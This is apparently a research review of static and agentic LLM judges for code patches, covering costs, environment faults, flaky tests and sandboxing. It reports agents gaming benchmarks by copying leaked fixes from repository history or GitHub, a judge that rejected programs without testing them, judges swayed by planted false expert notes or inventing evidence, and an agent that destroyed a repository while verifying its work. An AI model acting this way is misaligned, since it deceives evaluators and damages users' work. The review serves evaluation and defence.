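Suppose the payment system has 1,000 changes, 200 of them bad, and the static judge wrongly accepts 100 of the bad ones. It passes 300 changes to the agentic judge, which catches 60% of the wrong acceptances among them. The cascade still needs the $3,000 environment, so its extra cost is 300 × $7 + $3,000 = $5,100, ignoring the few cents for each static verdict. These numbers are again invented.

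| Method | Bad changes accepted | Extra cost of judging | Total with errors at $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static judge only | 100 | $0 | $500,000 |
| Cascade, static judge unsure about 80 of its 100 wrong acceptances | 52 | $5,100 | $265,100 |
| Cascade, static judge unsure about 10 of its 100 wrong acceptances | 94 | $5,100 | $475,100 |
| Agentic judge for every change | 40 | $10,000 | $210,000 |

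If the static judge usually has low confidence when it is wrong, the cascade is the cheapest choice when an error costs between about $106 and $408. Below that range, using the static judge alone is cheapest, and above it, using the agentic judge for every change is cheapest. If the static judge has high confidence when it is wrong, the cascade is never the cheapest choice. It beats the static judge only when an error costs more than $850, and at that point using the agentic judge for every change is cheaper still. Improving the agentic judge wouldn't help the cascade much in this case, because the cascade doesn't send it 90 of the 100 bad changes.

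Asking several static judges and sending only their disagreements for further checking may not solve this. In Iyengar's mathematics data, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A cascade that treated six matching votes as a clear case would accept all of those answers without further checking.

*LatentSift* (Han, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested a cascade on code. It started from a system like Jain and colleagues', in which a language model reads the trajectories behind 16 patches and discards half of the patches before any tests run. With one agent, writing the patches took about 850,000 tokens per issue and choosing among them took about 1,035,000. Reading the trajectories accounted for most of the second figure, so judging can use many tokens even without running code.

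LatentSift replaces the first reading with a filter that uses no extra tokens. While the coding model writes a patch, it represents the text internally as lists of numbers. The filter compares these with the numbers from earlier successful and failed runs, and keeps the half of the patches that look most like successes. This cut the tokens used to choose a patch by 62%. The share of issues solved went from 59.3% to 60.1%, a difference that could easily be noise. The method needs access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that sell closed models don't usually provide.

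The filter discarded every correct patch for only 2.3% of the issues that had at least one. But discarding half the patches at random would have lost every correct patch for only 6.8%, because there were often several among the 16. With another agent, the filter lost every correct patch for 7.9% of solvable issues, and keeping the runs with the fewest steps did slightly better (7.6%). Mistakes in a first stage matter less when there are many patches to choose from, but a reviewer of an ordinary pull request has only one. In that situation, Iyengar's filter rejected 23% of the correct patches.

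A team can replace the invented error rates above with rates measured on a small set of changes it already knows to be correct or faulty. Iyengar's planning method, which uses such measurements, came within 0.8 points of the best possible use of the budget in every setting. Each fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting. But the measurements go out of date when the coding agent changes. On a benchmark of short programs, the basic tests wrongly accepted a larger share of the faulty programs written by a stronger model, 31% for GPT-4o compared with 1.5% for Vicuna-7B. Li found the same tendency in diff-only judges.

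In a cascade, the team also has to check some of the static judge's confident verdicts, because nothing else would reveal the wrong ones. For the payment system, sending a random 5% of the 700 confident verdicts, or 35 changes, to the agentic judge would cost about $245. If the static judge were confidently wrong as often as in the table's worse case, it would have accepted four or five bad changes among those 35, and the agentic judge would catch about three of them.

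## What new ways of failing do tools bring?

A static judge can misread only what it is given, but an agentic judge can also go wrong while gathering evidence. It may open the wrong files, run the tests in a broken environment, come across the answer, or damage the code it is judging. As You and colleagues point out, its verdict can then look well supported even though the evidence is faulty.

### Using the tools badly

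Some judges do worse with an extra tool or stop using the ones they have. Adding memory lowered the DevAI judge's agreement with humans, and an early version of ARBITER learned to reject programs without testing them. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence that tools can lower accuracy, by comparing judges with and without tools on recordings of people using computers.

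People carried out pairs of office and design tasks whose instructions differed slightly. A recording counted as a success when the judge saw it with its own instruction and as a failure when the judge saw it with the other task's instruction, so even the failures looked finished. In one failure, the instruction asked for a logo with a triangle, but the recording showed somebody drawing a pentagon. Judges without tools received a screenshot of every step in a single call, while judges with tools chose which files and screenshots to open.

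The table covers the 528 harder items. Balanced accuracy is the average of the other two measures, so guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, without and with tools | Successes accepted, without and with | Failures rejected, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.6%, 80.9% | 56.4%, 71.8% | 80.7%, 90.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.4%, 77.7% | 70.0%, 65.6% | 84.7%, 89.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 77.6%, 70.4% | 93.8%, 75.3% | 61.5%, 65.4% |
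| Gemma 4 31B | 60.1%, 46.8% | 63.0%, 61.7% | 57.1%, 31.9% |

Tools made GPT-5.5 better at recognising both successes and failures. With tools, Qwen rejected slightly more of the failures but also many more of the successes. Gemma may have looked at too little of each recording. It opened an average of one screenshot per recording, compared with about 12 for GPT-5.5, although the median recording has 121 steps.

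The choice of harness can matter as much as the choice to use tools. Qwen scored 70.4% in OpenCode and 71.6% in Codex but only 51.2% in OpenHands, which is close to guessing. Lù and colleagues caution that their comparison changed the whole harness, including how it managed the model's context, so it cannot isolate the effect of choosing screenshots. The hard items may also have put Qwen at a disadvantage, because the researchers picked ones that three open models with tools, including another Qwen model, often got wrong. However, Qwen also did slightly worse with tools on the 683 easier items (93.6% compared with 96.0%). The tasks involved using computer applications, so the effects may differ in size when models judge patches.

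The survey by You and colleagues compared five agentic judges with three models that reason at length but use no tools. The results were similarly uneven across three benchmarks where a judge picks the better of two answers.

| Judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIR-Judge, which runs code | 89.1% | 83.7% | 66.7% |
| The other four agentic judges | 52.0% to 87.6% | 50.2% to 66.9% | 44.8% to 51.9% |
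| Three models without tools | 80.1% to 86.0% | 70.4% to 73.9% | 64.6% to 67.7% |

TIR-Judge beat the models without tools on two of the benchmarks, but the other four agentic judges mostly did worse than those models. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tools, because the judges run on different underlying models. The survey's definition of "agentic" is also broad enough to include a panel of models that each check one aspect of an answer. A judge can often compare two written answers without looking anything up, so tools have little chance to help on these benchmarks.

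### Mistaking a broken environment for a broken patch

A test can fail before it reaches the code under review. In an example from *MEnvAgent* (2026), a new test for Home Assistant, a home-automation program, stopped immediately because the pyrainbird package was missing. A judge that checks only whether the test run succeeded would blame the patch.

Even experts find it hard to build environments that avoid this. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks in a widely used coding benchmark. For 247 of these, the main problem was the environment or the software that grades the patches. One test needed a program that was not installed, so the test runner skipped it and the grader counted it as failed. On some projects, the test runner started up to 128 parallel processes for a small test file, crashed, and reported that no tests had run. Many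 of the repairs only narrowed the run to the relevant tests, so some of the 247 defects may not have caused a wrong verdict.

The usual check on an environment is that the reference patch passes and an empty patch fails. This can miss problems that affect only other solutions. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied Go projects where the judge had no network access and could use only the packages that the reference patch needed. The reference patches passed on all 11 tasks, but six of 15 other patches that the benchmark had accepted failed. All six passed once the researchers supplied the missing packages. They chose these tasks because they expected problems, so the 40% failure rate is not an estimate of how often this happens.

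One remedy is to have a second agent check each reported failure. In Zhou, Ren and colleagues' *SetupX* (2026), one agent looks for faults in a newly built environment and lists possible faults with evidence. Another agent runs one or two commands of its own to check each one, and dismisses it if the results contradict the evidence or the cause is external. An LLM judge could use the same procedure before rejecting a patch because of a failed test.

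A static judge cannot break an environment, but it can draw the same wrong conclusion from the log of a broken one. It is also less likely to notice the mistake, because it cannot rerun the test.

### Flaky tests and weak tests

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Even a low rate of these failures matters in a large test suite. If each of 1,000 tests fails by chance once in 10,000 runs, about 10% of runs of the suite will contain at least one failure that the patch didn't cause (1 − 0.9999^1000 = 0.095).

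Reading a test often does not reveal why it is flaky. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) examines 86 tests that had both passed and failed on the same version of the code. The test code and the log were enough to identify a cause for only 42% of them, and the rest needed further evidence from running the tests. Some test results also depend on the machine. *A Systematic Evaluation of Environmental Flakiness in JavaScript Tests* (2026) examines 116 JavaScript projects and identifies 28 tests whose results changed with the operating system, the browser or the version of Node.js, the program that runs the code.

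When a test fails, it is safer to run it several times on both the old and the new code and compare how often it fails. A judge that reruns the test only until it passes, then accepts the patch, could miss a real fault that appears only occasionally.

The opposite mistake is to treat a passing test as proof when the test checks too little. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch that was supposed to make Django reject any value other than True or False in a certain kind of database query. The patch checks whether the value is in (True, False), and it comes with its own test. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to True, so the patch still accepts 1 and fails the official test.

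Agents that check their own work make similar mistakes. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, one agent confirmed that a document compiled, but it didn't notice forbidden word substitutions in the text. Another confirmed that a rewritten database query gave the same output, but it didn't check whether the query was fast enough. Both checks gave correct results but didn't cover the whole task.

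A judge can also assess the tests before it relies on them, but if it gets this wrong, it may trust a test that it should have ignored. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes an agent that explores a repository and decides whether a task's tests match the task description. Compared with human labels, the agent achieved an F1 of about 79 out of 100, or 81 when it also had the reference patch. It did better at deciding whether the description was clear, scoring 91 to 92 in the same two set-ups.

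### Verdicts that do not depend on the evidence

A judge can run the right checks, read the results correctly, and still return the wrong verdict. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) showed this by adding a false note to the judges' instructions saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The four judges had tools and the full trajectory, and the tasks included issues from SWE-bench Verified. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that had been correct without it, depending on the judge and the dataset.

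In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows of data into a new database. The judge confirmed that all 200 had arrived whether or not the note was present, but failed the agent when it was. Three models, including one of the judges, classified the causes of such reversals. In 67% and 75% of the two Claude judges' reversals, the judge reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note, as in this case. The other judges more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence.

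The Claude judges changed their verdicts somewhat more often on runs where they took more steps to investigate, perhaps partly because difficult cases need more steps. On most of the datasets, the judges were easier to persuade to reject good work than to accept bad work. On SWE-bench Verified, they were easier to persuade to accept bad work, which is worse for a team that relies on the judge to keep out faulty patches.

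Adding a line telling the judge not to defer to earlier reviews reduced these harmful reversals from 18% to 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But a note that contradicts the judge is sometimes right, and the line also reduced the share of the judge's wrong verdicts that such notes corrected from 30% to 12%. The line therefore prevents 13 harmful reversals per 100 correct verdicts and loses 18 useful ones per 100 wrong verdicts, so it is worth adding if the judge is right in more than about 58% (18/31) of the cases where a note contradicts it.

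In a cascade, the second judge will therefore probably be more independent if it does not see the first one's verdict. Such notes can also sway static judges. Brown and colleagues cite several studies in which claims attributed to experts swayed judges that only read text.

The evidence can also be useless from the start. Aly, Assaf and Kobti argued in *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?* (September 2026) that evidence must meet two conditions when a judge compares two programs. It must be independent of the programs, because otherwise the judge only rereads them and agrees. It must also differ between them, because evidence that is the same for both cannot show which is better.

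A system called MARCH was tested on pairs of programs, one correct and one with a subtle bug. One model writes an assessment of each program, another turns that assessment into a list of claims, and a third checks the claims without access to the first model's reasoning. The program with more confirmed claims wins. None of the models runs any code. The system generated the same questions for both programs in 76.6% of comparisons, and the checker confirmed 80.7% of the claims. As a result, MARCH rated most pairs as equally good, which counts as a wrong answer. It was right in only 20.7% of comparisons, while the same underlying model was right in 73.4% when asked directly.

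Aly and colleagues then let the system decline to answer when its questions about both programs were the same. They can detect this from its logs before the checker runs, without knowing the right answers. The system now answered 50.6% of comparisons and was right in 36.9% of those. (It is unclear how this fits with the 76.6% above, which would leave fewer than a quarter of comparisons to answer.)

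The published figures imply that the system had been right in only about 4% of the comparisons it now declined ((20.7 − 0.506 × 36.9) / 49.4 = 0.04), so the rule discarded very few correct answers. But its accuracy on the comparisons it still judged, 36.9%, is worse than picking one of the two programs at random. The rule is useful as a warning that a judge has no basis for its verdict, but it does not make this judge accurate enough to use.

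The same idea works for tests. Guo and colleagues kept a generated test only if it first failed on the old code and the failure didn't come from the environment. Their reviewers judged patches that GPT-5.4 had written for real issues, and could also answer "uncertain".

Their results depended heavily on the quality of the checks. When GPT-4.1 received an organised but unchecked list of possible problems, it rejected 91% of the faulty patches and 86% of the good ones, so the list mostly made it reject more patches. When the six reviewers received the official test results, two judged all 122 patches correctly. This is only an upper bound, because the same tests had decided which patches were good.

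With generated tests and automated code checks instead, the system rejected 76% of the faulty patches and 66% of the good ones. It got 33% of its verdicts wrong. About 74% of these patches were faulty, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been wrong only 26% of the time. Most of the false rejections came from cases the automatic checks had left unresolved. The reviewer could have answered "uncertain" in these cases but often rejected the patch.

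Another remedy is to attach evidence to the verdict that others can check. He, Wang and colleagues note that an observed failure supports a verdict more directly than a cited line of code. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) returns each verdict with a record of its checks and the questions they left open. In one case, the benchmark had accepted a program that violated the task's stated conditions, and the system saved an example that anyone could run to see the violation.

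### Evidence that gives away the answer

Most benchmarks use issues that a project has already fixed, so the fix may still be in the repository's history. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) reports that the environments for one set of 300 issues contained later commits (saved changes), including the reference fixes. After the researchers removed those commits, Claude Opus 4.7's success rate fell by 8.0 percentage points, and none of the eight models tested improved.

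*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that searched the repository's history before editing any code, found a commit with the same change as the official fix, and copied it almost line for line. Agents can also find fixes online. Dan and colleagues report that one model copied solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that it solved only 237 of those tasks when they blocked access to the site.

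These were coding agents, but a judge with the same access could look up the merged fix and compare the patch with it, so its measured accuracy would overstate how well it judges new pull requests. Test files that reveal the expected behaviour can cause the same problem, which is a good reason to withhold them, as Deng and colleagues did with ARBITER.

A static judge cannot search the repository's history for the fix, but it may have seen the fix during training. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) distinguishes these two problems. A model can use a leaked fix that it has not memorised. Researchers can prevent this by removing the later commits from the repository, but that does not change what the model learned in training.

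The usual remedy is to delete the later history and block the network, but this may not be enough. In training runs that the Qwen Team protected this way, agents still searched the history in 21% of attempts, though these attempts succeeded slightly less often than average. In 4.3% of attempts, agents retrieved an existing solution by some route, and 72% of those attempts passed the tests, compared with 60% overall.

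Reviewers of a new pull request should keep the earlier history, since it can explain why the code looks as it does. A benchmark can likewise keep the history up to just before the fix. Deleting all of it is safer but removes evidence that a real reviewer would have.

### A judge that changes what it is judging

Running a test can create files, change a database or leave a program running. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, an agent that had been told to verify its work set up a repository to publish a website automatically. To prepare for another test, it deleted the repository and the publishing script. It tried to rebuild everything but failed the task, which the same model had passed without the instruction to verify. Another agent failed because it tested its set-up by publishing sample pages and left them there.

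Both agents were checking their own work, but a separate judge in the same workspace could do similar damage. The judge might then reject a patch because of a fault the judge itself had caused, or pass the damaged code on to the next reviewer.

Smaller changes can be harder to notice. Python saves compiled versions of source files and reuses them if the source files seem unchanged. Dan and colleagues found a case where an agent set its changes aside and then restored them. The compiled files from the old code still looked up to date, so the tests ran the old code instead of the patch. A judge that switches between the old and new code to compare their behaviour could cause the same error.

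The two main ways to prevent this are to stop the judge from changing anything that matters and to give each judge its own copy of the workspace. *SetupX* takes the first approach and bars the verifier that works alongside the main agent from installing packages or editing files. Similarly, the separate critic in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* may run checks but not modify the work. *CWE-bench* (2026) takes the second approach for a panel of judges that assess security repairs. A separate copy is better for a judge that writes new tests, because it needs to create files. Dan and colleagues also apply each finished patch to a fresh copy before grading it, which removes any other changes the coding agent made. A static judge needs none of these precautions because it has no access to the workspace.

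### Running a stranger's code

A judge that runs a pull request is running code that nobody has approved yet. The code may be harmful or careless, so the judge needs a sandbox with as few permissions as possible, which should hold no passwords and have no access to production systems. Ding et al. ran all their patches and tests without network access because they did not know where the code came from. In *CWE-bench*, the coding agents can connect only to their model provider. You et al. also recommend explicit rules for when a judge must stop and when it must pass a case to a person.

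Text in a repository is untrusted input, and some of it may be written to sway the judge. Static judges are equally exposed because they read the same text, but they can only return a bad verdict, while an agentic judge might also take a harmful action.

Blocking network access in the sandbox can cause wrong verdicts because some tests need the network. In one Go project, even the reference patch failed in every run without network access because the tests had to download packages. But the restriction did not change the result for any of the 59 accepted Go patches it could have affected. With so few patches, the true rate of wrong rejections could still be almost 5%. A judge should treat a failure caused by a blocked connection as unknown instead of counting it against the patch.

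### Would the judge reach the same verdict again?

Fixed tests in a fixed environment are very repeatable. Ding and colleagues reran 1,929 evaluations of patches from an earlier experiment three times each, and only two gave mixed results. Running the tests with a sixteenth of the processing power changed the majority result for only those two.

Reproducing a verdict months later is slightly harder. In 23 cases (1.2%), every rerun on the first machine disagreed with the original result. Nine of these involved tests that needed a web page the sandbox could not reach, and seven followed a change in the list of required tests. The other seven disagreements had no clear cause and disappeared on a second machine. Rebuilding the environments with newer software changed 16 results (0.8%). All of these patches came from three well-maintained Python projects, so other projects may be less stable.

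An agentic judge adds another source of variation, because it may choose different files and write different tests on each run. Static judges vary too, as the repeated reviews in *SWR-Bench* showed. A majority vote over several runs can reduce this variation for both kinds of judge, but it can't correct mistakes that most runs share. An agentic judge can save its tests and the environment they ran in, so another reviewer can repeat the check even if a new run of the judge would test something else.
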